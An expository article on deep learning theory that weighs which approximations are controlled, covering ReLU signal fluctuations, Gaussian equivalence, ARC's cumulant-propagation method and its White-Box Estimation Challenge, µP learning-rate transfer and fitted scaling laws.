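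## Controlled and uncontrolled approximations

Experiments can show that an unproved approximation worked for the networks somebody tested. Anyone who wants to use it on a different network needs a reason to expect that it will work there too. Physicists call an approximation controlled if the calculation itself supplies that reason, which comes down to four tests:

1. It has a named small parameter, whose value one can work out for the network in question.
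2. The error shrinks at a known rate as the parameter shrinks, for instance in proportion to its square.
3. Someone can calculate the next term and see how much it changes the answer.
4. The calculation predicts where it will break down.

An approximation can pass all four tests without a proof. One that fails the first usually fails the others too, and then the only evidence for it is experimental.

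### Fluctuations in a ReLU network

The size of the signals in an untrained ReLU network makes a good example because an exact answer is available for comparison. Take a network without biases whose weights have variance 2/n, the critical value. Let M_ℓ be the mean squared activation in layer ℓ, the average of the squared outputs of its n units. With layer ℓ − 1 held fixed, the weighted sums in layer ℓ are √(2M_(ℓ−1)) u_i, where the u_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so

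M_ℓ = R_ℓ M_(ℓ−1), where R_ℓ = (2/n) Σ_i ReLU(u_i)²

R_ℓ has mean 1 and variance 5/n, the relative variance found earlier for a single layer. Its distribution doesn't depend on the layers below, so the factors from different layers are independent, and each has a mean square of 1 + 5/n. After L layers, the relative variance of the mean squared activation is

(1 + 5/n)^L − 1 = 5L/n + 25L(L − 1)/(2n²) + …

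The left-hand side is exact at any width. Seleznova and Kutyniok prove the lemma behind it in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), and *How to Start Training* (2018) contains an earlier theorem about the same mean and variance. A first-order calculation like Roberts and Yaida's keeps only 5L/n. The table compares this term with the exact value for n = 256.

| Layers | First term, 5L/n | First two terms | Exact |
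|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 5 | 17 | 140 |

The small parameter is u = 5L/n. While u is small, the first term's error is roughly u²/2. The second term is easy to calculate. The approximation should fail when u reaches about 1, which at this width happens at 51 layers. The expansion therefore passes all four tests. In this case there is also a proof that the first term is too low by at most e^u − 1 − u.

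The second row shows that the first term can be a poor approximation in Roberts and Yaida's middle regime, where L/n is small but not negligible. When L/n is 32/256, or one eighth, the first term misses more than a quarter of the variance. For 256 layers, it takes about nine terms to come within 5 percent of the variance.

*The Neural Covariance SDE* (2022) notes that if the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces L/n. A single layer of 10 units adds as much to this sum as about 26 layers of 256 units.

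### The order of limits

Theorists often simplify a calculation by letting a large number go to infinity. With two large numbers, the answer can depend on which limit they take first. If the width n goes to infinity at fixed depth L, the relative variance (1 + 5/n)^L − 1 goes to zero and stays there however many layers one adds afterwards. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the relative variance grows without limit. If both grow with L/n fixed at λ, it approaches e^(5λ) − 1. For 256 layers of 256 units, this joint limit gives 147, close to the exact 140, while the width-first limit gives zero.

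The neural tangent kernel behaves similarly. Theorems that let the width go to infinity first find the same kernel for every random start. Seleznova and Kutyniok let depth and width grow together. At the critical weight variance, with a fixed number of inputs, the kernel value K of an input with itself satisfies

E[K²]/E[K]² → (e^(5λ)/2λ) [1 − (1 − e^(−4λ))/4λ]

This ratio would be 1 if K were the same in every network. It is 1.45 when λ = 0.1 and about 56 when λ = 1. Seleznova and Kutyniok checked their formulas on networks of 100, 200 and 500 units per layer, with 500 random starts for each setting, and found good agreement. If the weight variance is below 2/n, the ratio goes to 1 even in the joint limit, but signals fade with depth.

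An assumption that is harmless in one limit can matter in another. Calculations of the kernel often treat the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. The resulting error is of order 1/n per layer, where n is the width, so it disappears at infinite width. Over L layers, it can accumulate to a factor of about (1 + 1/n)^L in some averages, which is a 13 percent error for 32 layers of 256 units.

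Simon and colleagues think a theory of scaling laws will probably also need a joint limit, in which the dataset grows with the model. A model with infinitely many parameters can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so a limit in which only the model grows can't describe how the loss depends on model size.

### Series that get worse with more terms

The series for the ReLU network has finitely many terms, so adding them all gives the exact answer. Many expansions in physics are only asymptotic. If one keeps a fixed number of terms, the error vanishes as the parameter shrinks, but at any fixed value of the parameter the full series diverges. *Perturbative methods for non-parametric instrumental variable* (2026) uses the standard example, an integral that Euler studied:

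E(z) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t)/(1 + zt) dt ~ 1 − z + 2z² − 6z³ + 24z⁴ − …

The coefficient of z^k is (−1)^k k!. For z = 0.1, the integral is 0.91563. Stopping at the z term gives 0.9, and stopping at z⁹ gives 0.91546, which is within 0.02 percent. After z¹⁰ the terms start to grow, because k! then grows faster than 10^k. Stopping at z²⁰ gives 0.932, and stopping at z²⁵ gives −0.2. The best place to stop is near k = 1/z. For z = 0.5, the most accurate partial sum is 1 − z = 0.5, which is 31 percent below the true value.

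The error at the best stopping point is comparable to e^(−1/z), whose power series in z has only zero coefficients. *The Power of Perturbation Theory* (2017) points out that two functions that differ by such a term have the same series, so the series alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

Borel summation can often recover the lost precision. It divides the kth coefficient by k!, adds up the new series, and then reverses the division with an integral. In Euler's example, the division leaves 1 − t + t² − …, which is 1/(1 + t), and the integral gives E(z) exactly. *Introductory Lectures on Resurgence* (2025) calls truncation the wrong way to use such a series, because extra terms improve the answer when Borel summation is used. But the method needs many terms. For trained networks, Roberts and Yaida calculated only the first correction, which is too little to show whether the series converges.

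### Parameters that are not small

A calculation can have a well-defined small parameter that isn't small in practice. According to Ringel, a trained network approaches the simplest infinite-width description, a Gaussian process, only if its width is much larger than the number of training examples, a condition he calls "very unrealistic". The MNIST network for which Dziugaite and Roy computed their bound had about 92 training images per hidden unit. Berthier's formal derivation of the central flow has a small parameter ε, but ε has no given value for the loss of a real network.

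Sometimes theorists can find a better parameter. Ringel's example is regression with a fixed kernel on P examples whose labels have noise of variance T. If the model's squared error is small compared with T, one can expand in the ratio of the two. To first order, the model learns each eigenfunction of the kernel separately. It recovers a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + T/P)

of the target's component along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ_k. With T = 1 and P = 1,000, it recovers 91 percent of a component with eigenvalue 0.01 and 9 percent of one with eigenvalue 0.0001.

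The expansion fails when T is close to zero, which is the usual case for networks that fit their training data exactly. Ringel and collaborators addressed this with the renormalization group, a method from physics that removes the finest details of a system step by step. They remove the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are too small for the model to learn. Each removed eigenfunction acts like extra label noise, so T increases by the sum of the removed eigenvalues. Kernels for real data typically have a long tail of small eigenvalues, and if their sum is large enough, the expansion works again.

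### Replacing features with Gaussian ones

Many calculations assume that a complicated quantity is Gaussian. In a random feature model, p hidden units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. Gaussian equivalence replaces the hidden units' outputs with Gaussian variables of the same means and covariances, and assumes that the training and test errors stay the same. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) distinguishes this claim from two others that go by the same name. One is that the trained model's score on a new input is Gaussian, and the other is that its trained weights are Gaussian.

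*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the known theorems. They cover random features with many loss functions when the number of examples m, the number of input coordinates d and p all grow in proportion. For ridge regression, which uses squared error and a penalty on large weights, they also cover cases where p and m grow as other powers of d. Researchers have found the Gaussian predictions remarkably accurate for features from trained networks and for real data, though no theorem covers these cases.

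Wen and colleagues then studied a case where it fails, in which m and p grow as d². They used 50 input coordinates, 1,250 examples and ReLU features, and compared two targets with the same Gaussian equivalent. One target depended on a single direction in the input, and the other was a random polynomial of all the coordinates. For the random polynomial, the Gaussian predictions were right whether training and testing used squared error or classification losses. For the single-direction target, they were right only when both training and testing used squared error.

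A simplified version of the model shows why. The score on a new input contains a multiple of

(g² − 1)/√2

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. This term has mean 0 and variance 1, and squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the difference from a Gaussian doesn't matter there. It does matter for classification, because the term is positive only 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a Gaussian. Rare events are worse still. The term exceeds 4 about 1 percent of the time, while a standard Gaussian does so about 3 times in 100,000.

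The fix is to treat the important direction exactly and replace only the rest with Gaussian variables. Wen and colleagues prove that the distribution of the training error then differs from the true one by at most d^(−c), in a suitable measure, once d is large enough. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so it can't provide an error bar for a particular prediction. At d = 50, for example, the bound would be 0.02 if c were 1 but 0.68 if c were 0.1. The corrected model still matched the simulations, even though the theorem assumes a polynomial activation function and a smooth loss, and so excludes ReLU and the hinge loss, one of the losses in the experiment.

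It also predicted how many features the model needs to fit its training labels perfectly. For purely random labels, it needs half as many features as examples, which agrees with Cover's result of two patterns per weight. For labels that depend on one direction, the purely Gaussian model gave the wrong number. Another way to improve on a Gaussian approximation is to keep higher cumulants, which the next section tests on random networks.

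Replacing real data with Gaussian data is harder to justify, because there is usually no parameter that measures how far the data are from Gaussian. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) uses a formula derived for Gaussian data to predict how a kernel method's error falls with more examples. The formula works on some real datasets but gets worse as the data become simpler, and on a tabular dataset it gives only the rough trend. It also fails on Gaussian data if the kernel is too narrow. The paper attributes some failures to data that are not "Gaussian enough", but acknowledges that this phrase has no precise meaning, so a user with a new dataset would have to try the formula to find out whether it works.

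### How the approximations compare

A small parameter controls only the errors that shrink with it. The replica method gave an incorrect value of 1.27 for binary weights because of a wrong assumption about symmetry, and increasing n would not have corrected it.

| Approximation | Small parameter | Error estimate | Proof status | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tangent kernel | 1/n, at fixed depth and dataset size | explicit, but requires enormous widths | theorem | feature learning; depth comparable to width |
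| First 1/n correction | L/n | size of the next term | formal derivation, with an exact check for ReLU signals | 5L/n near 1 or larger |
| Replica method | 1/n, but none for the assumed symmetry | none in general | theorems for some models | capacity of 1.27 for binary weights |
| Central flow | ε, in an idealized loss | size of the next term | formal derivation | very large learning rates; activation functions with corners |
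| Gaussian features | 1/d | d^(−c) with unknown c, for the repaired version | theorems for several scalings | single-direction targets without squared error, when m and p grow as d² |
| Gaussian data in place of real data | none | none | none for real datasets | simple and tabular data |
| Presumption of independence | none | none | none in general | x and x + 1 both prime |

### Does control carry over to trained transformers?

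The controlled results in the table concern untrained networks, fixed features or simplified losses. A trained transformer fits none of these cases, so critics can object that control in an idealized model is irrelevant to it. For example, the ReLU calculation requires independent weights, but they stop being independent after the first training step.

Seleznova and Kutyniok's experiments support this objection. They proved that when the weight variance is below 2/n, the first step of gradient descent on a single example hardly changes the tangent kernel of a wide, deep network. But when they trained networks with 20 layers of 300 units on MNIST, the kernel changed considerably even with the variance below 2/n, and its values became larger for pairs of images in the same class.

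Simon and colleagues again reply that a theory can be useful before it covers a whole language model, and their best example is µP. Its theory describes infinitely wide networks, while developers train models whose width is far smaller than the dataset. Good learning rates still carry over between model sizes. Recent measurements suggest that these rates depend mainly on a few network statistics that converge quickly as the width grows. If so, having a dataset much larger than the width weakens the approximation less than the theory alone would suggest.

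The critics are right that none of the error estimates in the table applies to a trained transformer. But a controlled calculation still predicts how the error should change with the parameter, and experimenters can check this. They can train the same model at several widths and compare each with the infinite-width prediction. If the gap halves whenever the width doubles, as a 1/n correction implies, they have evidence that the approximation is controlled over the range they tested. If the gap levels off instead, the theory is missing an effect that does not vanish as width increases.

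## A test case: predicting a random network's average output from its weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, ARC, May 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. The method combines a theorem, an expansion in 1/n and a heuristic argument in one calculation.

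The network has L hidden layers of n units and no biases. Its weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, the critical value for ReLU, and each input x consists of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. The task is to find the average of f(x; θ) over x for one particular set of weights θ. Roberts and Yaida instead held the input fixed and averaged over the weights. That average is zero for every output, because the last layer's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so it doesn't help with this task.

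The standard method, sampling, runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. One run takes on the order of n² operations per layer, so reaching a squared error of ε² takes on the order of n²/ε² operations at fixed depth.

### Cumulant propagation

In the first layer, each weighted sum z_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s_i² = Σ_j W_ij², so the average of ReLU(z_i) is exactly s_i/√(2π). In the second layer, the averages depend on how the first layer's outputs vary together, and those outputs are not Gaussian. The method therefore has to pass a description of their joint distribution to the second layer.

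Cumulants provide this description. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. A third-order cumulant is the part of E[XYZ] that means and covariances don't account for:

κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − κ(X,Y)κ(Z) − κ(X,Z)κ(Y) − κ(Y,Z)κ(X) − κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

For Gaussian variables, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 as an application of the presumption of independence. It tracks cumulants up to some order K and presumes that the rest are negligible:

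1. Start with the inputs, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants exactly. For covariances the rule is κ(z_i, z_j) = Σ_ab W_ia W_jb κ(h_a, h_b), where h is the layer below, and each higher order uses one more copy of W.
3. At each activation function, update them approximately.
4. At the output, read off the means.

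Step 3 uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. For a standard Gaussian z,

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

If two Gaussian units have variance 1 and covariance c, this gives

Cov[ReLU(z_i), ReLU(z_j)] = c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

Two different units typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. At width 256 this is 1/16, and the first term alone is about 2 percent too low. This error shrinks as the width grows. When i = j, the same formula should give a unit's variance, but c is then 1 and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true value, 0.341. This 27 percent error is the same at every width.

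Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever an index repeats. To fix this, Wu and colleagues expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, so the variance comes from the average of ReLU(z)², which they can calculate exactly for a Gaussian unit. When K is odd, they also track the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 whose indices repeat in pairs. For K = 1 this sum is the total variance of a layer, which is useful because the next layer's weights are random, so each unit there has a variance close to 2/n times the total.

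Wu and colleagues found both fixes through their theoretical error analysis. When they removed them, the error stopped falling with width.

Third-order cumulants form an n × n × n array, which takes a lot of computation to carry through a layer. For K of 3 or more, a factorized version stores the array as products of smaller ones and reduces the time by a factor of n. The table shows how squared error and time depend on the width at fixed depth.

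| Highest order K | Squared error | Time for cumulant propagation | Time for sampling to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3, factorized | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |

### Theorem, conjecture and measurement

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the factorized method reaches a squared error of order ε², averaged over random weights, in time of order n/ε². This is faster than sampling by a factor of n. The result requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and to shrink no faster than polynomially in n. For larger ε², they prove only that the basic method matches sampling.

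ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks in most of their experiments, although they expect more work would extend it. The theorem also contains unspecified constants that may depend on the depth. It guarantees that the method wins at some width but does not give that width.

For the effect of depth they have only a conjecture. It states that the squared error, divided by the variance of a single output, is at most

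c_K (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on K. The ratio L/n also controls the fluctuations in signal size calculated in the previous section.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. Wu and colleagues took the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. In some cases with four layers, they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Raising K could also increase the error in narrow networks, much as adding terms can make an asymptotic series less accurate.

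These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often does worse than sampling when compared by running time, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, each final unit output 1 if its weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average was a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples, the third-order method had a typical error below 30 percent on probabilities near 1 in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would almost always produce no events, and a single event would make its estimate 100 times too high. The method continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. A later section discusses whether estimating such small probabilities could help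 prevent catastrophic failures.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd then invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible algorithms would use no sampling. Entries competed for the lowest score, which was the squared error on the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, or by 10 percent if the entry used less than that.

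AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) specified networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, eight times as deep as the paper's main example. The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the contestant skye_nygaard (2026) describes one of the stronger published entries. Since the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with the length of its input, the only hard part is averaging over the input's direction. The entry used 66,048 fixed directions instead of random ones, consisting of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. The average of any polynomial of degree 5 or less over these directions equals its average over the whole sphere. The squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. Faster matrix multiplication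 also reduced the computation to 64 percent of the budget.

This method is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it runs the network on a fixed set of inputs and never analyzes the weights. The published expansions did much worse:

- Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, describe a mechanistic entry based on Wu and colleagues' method. Cipo, in *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, explains that it changes how the method compresses its description of each layer.
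- *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* calibrated a similar calculation and compared it with a sampling entry from the same contestant.
- *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* found that second-order propagation consistently overestimated the final averages. Multiplying them by about 0.992 cut the squared error by a factor of three, but this number came from fitting and not from a derivation.

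| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score on public networks (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| skye_nygaard | fixed directions | 1.55 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation*, comparison entry | sampling | 3.07 |
| Plain sampling | random inputs | about 6.5 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | modified cumulant propagation | 16.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation*, main entry | calibrated expansion | 17.7 |
| *Characterizing a systematic scale bias* | rescaled second-order expansion | 24.5 |

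The organizers' summary, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), agrees with the table that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. The table's scores come from 50 public networks, but a rerun on unseen networks decides the prizes. The table also leaves out contestants who kept their methods private. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that these included whoever led the public leaderboard at the end of the phase.

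The compute budget also matters. jamesrahenry compared an expansion with plain sampling, giving each only enough computation for about 512 runs at width 256. With 32 layers, they were about equally accurate. More runs keep reducing the sampling error, but reducing an expansion's error requires adding higher orders.

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to help cumulant methods. The compute budget still allowed about 65,000 runs. In September, 504aldo, a contestant then ranked about tenth, published *Everything we tried*, a detailed account of a third-order method. It reports a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ using a quarter of the budget. The resulting score was about 200 times better than that of pure sampling.

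This result depended on higher cumulants. ARC's second-order example had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 180 times larger than this result's. Setting the third cumulants to zero in the last layer alone made the error ten times larger. The factorized algorithm from the paper would have used 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo rearranged the calculation and compressed the contributions of earlier layers.

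One of the improvements has no theoretical explanation. Treating the fourth cumulants in full took too much computation, so 504aldo replaced part of that treatment with a multiple of the covariance matrix, using multipliers fitted on eight networks. This nearly halved the error. The AI model Claude wrote all the code for the entry, and 504aldo chose the experiments and checked the results.

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | L/n | (L/n)³ |
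|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's main example | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 0.000004 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 0.002 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 0.000004 |

The Phase 1 result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a fixed depth and a sufficiently large width. But nobody could have used the theorem to predict that expansions would do worse than sampling in Phase 1 and better in Phase 2. The conjecture is more useful. For K = 3, its error bound is 512 times larger in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, where it is the same as in the paper's main example. But the constants c_K are unknown, so the conjecture doesn't give the actual error. Two network shapes are also too few to show that L/n is exactly the right ratio.

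### Extending the method to trained networks

The method relies on the weights being independent and random. ARC expects a few particular high-order cumulants to become much more important in a trained network. Suppose training makes one unit respond only when five others are active together. A third-order method would ignore the fifth-order cumulant of those five units. Tracking every fifth-order cumulant would be impractical, since a layer of 256 units has more than 9 billion of them.

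The explanation ARC hopes to build during training would therefore include "advice" about which cumulants to track, and ARC would update this advice after every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the estimator could analyze the structure and treat the rest as noise. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying to its weights a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a short description of the function's output rather than of the weights.

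Wu and colleagues have made a small start on training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on an estimate of the loss computed without samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights move away from their random initial values.

For real data, the method would have to estimate the cumulants of the inputs from examples. Fischer and colleagues did this in a simple case in 2022, when they measured the means and covariances of each class of MNIST digits and trained small networks by propagating these statistics through the layers. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows with width, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

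## Which theories have given practitioners usable predictions

Engineers who train large models, like the contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, can use any method that works, and they will adopt a rule that has no proof or even an explanation if it saves them computation. They routinely tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, and they forecast the loss that a training run will reach. Simon and colleagues count both kinds of prediction among the practical benefits of theory, although the forecasts came from measurement and only the transfer of settings came from theorems.

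### Deriving µP

The best learning rate for an ordinary network changes with its width. Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but doing so on the largest models is too expensive. The maximal update parameterization (µP) is a set of scaling rules that aims to keep the best learning rate the same at every width.

Take a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of n units and one output:

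h = Ux

z = Wφ(h)

f = v · φ(z)

Suppose training uses Adam, which moves each weight by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. We want the entries of h and z to have a size that doesn't depend on n. We also want one training step to change h, z and f by amounts that don't depend on n.

The rules follow from how fast sums grow. A sum of n terms grows like √n if the terms have independent signs, as with the usual choice of starting weights, and like n if they all have the same sign.

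Each entry of h is a sum of d terms, and d stays fixed as the network gets wider. The starting variance of U and its learning rate therefore don't depend on n.

Each entry z_i is a sum of n terms W_ij φ(h_j). The starting weights are independent, so they need the usual variance of 1/n. The updates depend on the input, because the gradient for W_ij is a factor for unit i multiplied by φ(h_j). Adam therefore moves W_ij in a direction that depends on the sign of φ(h_j). On the same input, all n changes push z_i the same way and together move it by about ηn, so the learning rate η for W must shrink as 1/n.

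The same count gives a learning rate of 1/n for v. The starting weights in v must also be smaller than usual. Training pushes each φ(z_i) in a direction that depends on the sign of v_i, so the resulting changes in f all have the same sign too. Their sum stays bounded only if each v_i is about 1/n in size, which means a variance of about 1/n².

| Layer | Starting variance | Learning rate with Adam |
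|---|---|---|
| Input (U) | independent of n | independent of n |
| Hidden (W) | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output (v) | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

Someone who finds the best learning rate at width 256 and then builds a network of width 8,192 would divide the rates for the hidden and output layers by 32 and leave the input layer's rate unchanged. In a language model, the input layer is the embedding, a table with n numbers for each token, where n is the width.

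### Where µP came from

Greg Yang and Edward Hu found these rules in 2020 through a much longer derivation. They used Yang's Tensor Programs to classify the ways of scaling initialization and learning rates with powers of the width, and proved that any stable choice leads either to feature learning or to training with a fixed kernel. µP is the choice that lets every layer learn as much as possible without its activations diverging.

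*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* recounts how Yang built on earlier calculations at Google Brain of how signals travel through random networks. The post describes µP as perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. A toy model is enough to derive the µP rules, as critics say, but the limit theorems came first.

Both derivations show that activations change by similar amounts at different widths. Researchers hope that the best learning rate then stays the same too. Neither derivation proves this. Soufiane Hayou proved it in 2025 for deep linear networks trained under µP, but for transformers the evidence is experimental.

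Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published the first large tests in 2022. They tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. The trained model beat BERT-large's published scores. They then transferred settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning the smaller model took 7 percent as much computation as training the larger one.

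Many developers have since adopted µP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several such models with public training recipes, including ones from Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used µP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 transfer paper.

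### Why transfer works in practice

Kosson and colleagues tested the assumption that makes the updates add up. They wrote the relative change in a layer's outputs Y after a weight update ΔW as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = R × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where R compares how strongly the layer's inputs line up with the update and with the existing weights. µP assumes that R grows as √n. In a network 16 times as wide, the relative weight update should then be a quarter as large.

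In training runs of LLaMA-style language models, R initially matched µP's assumption but soon fell to about 1 at every width. This can happen when the batch is large compared with the width, because an update that combines many inputs doesn't line up well with any one of them. From then on, the relative updates should be equal at all widths, but µP makes them too small in wide networks.

Weight decay corrects this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, usually by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth that the updates cause, and the relative update settles at a size proportional to √(ηλ). µP divides η by 16 for a network 16 times as wide. If λ stays the same, the relative update settles at a quarter of its former size. If the developer multiplies λ by 16, which is called independent weight decay, that size doesn't change. Several teams had already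 found that learning rates transfer well only with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues explain that it works by cancelling µP's scaling for most of training. µP then mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely replace it with a longer or stronger warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested which differences between µP and a standard recipe account for µP's benefit. Their standard recipe divides the hidden layers' learning rate by n, as µP does, but differs from µP in four ways. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations of these differences and found that one of them, the embedding's learning rate, accounts for nearly the whole benefit. The standard recipe divides this rate by n as well, which makes the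 embedding learn too slowly in wide models and destabilizes training. Keeping the rate constant across widths made the standard recipe transfer about as well as µP, and slowing the embedding in µP brought the instability back.

They also measured how much a slightly wrong learning rate matters. With ν for the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, they fitted the final loss by

L = L_∞ + An^(−α) + ½Cn^γ (ν − ν_∞ − Bn^(−β))²

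The last term is the penalty for missing the best rate at width n. If a developer uses ν_∞, the best rate for infinite width, the penalty is proportional to n^(γ−2β). The loss that more width could still remove is An^(−α). The ratio of the penalty to this loss is proportional to n^κ, where κ = α − 2β + γ. In one µP experiment κ was −2.64, so each doubling of the width shrank the penalty about sixfold relative to the loss that more width could remove. Weight decay made the losses easier to fit, but it made transfer less robust when the training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, as they do in most large runs.

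Both papers find that transfer works even though conditions in the derivation fail. The derivation of µP also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width goes to infinity, whereas language models train for many more steps than their layers have units. The rule is therefore more trustworthy than its derivation. Developers also found by experiment that the wrong kind of weight decay spoils transfer, which the derivation did not predict.

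The same issue arises with depth, because a residual network adds up the contributions of its layers. With L layers, each contribution needs a factor of 1/√L if the contributions are independent, but 1/L if they line up. In 2023 Yang and colleagues derived 1/√L for networks whose residual blocks have one layer each, and found problems with every choice for deeper blocks, such as those in transformers. Heuristic reasoning had narrowed the options to two, and in 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues at the chipmaker Cerebras chose between them by experiment. In their transformers, the best learning rate drifted with depth under 1/√L and stayed nearly constant under 1/L. Their full set of rules, CompleteP, needed 12 to 34 percent less computation than earlier methods.

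### Fitted scaling laws

Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes scaling laws as a guide to dividing a computing budget between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget, doubling one requires halving the other.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their fits that the best number of parameters, N, grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, and that the number of training tokens, D, grows only as C^0.27. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 155 times larger and train it on 6.5 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

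Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss by

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can fully predict what people write. Minimizing this formula for a fixed product ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

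or about C^0.45. Two other methods, which didn't use the formula, gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as its earlier model Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
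| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of benchmarks despite being a quarter of its size.

Later researchers traced much of Kaplan and colleagues' error to their small models. Kaplan and colleagues had left some of the parameters and computation out of their counts, used a warmup that was too long for short runs, and not retuned the optimizer for each model size. These choices slightly changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolation magnified the error. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit also had a problem. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the published plots and got α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values, the best N grows as C^0.51, which agrees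 better with the other two methods.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also minimizes only the cost of training. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one on more tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *llm scaling laws and the 680 billion question*.

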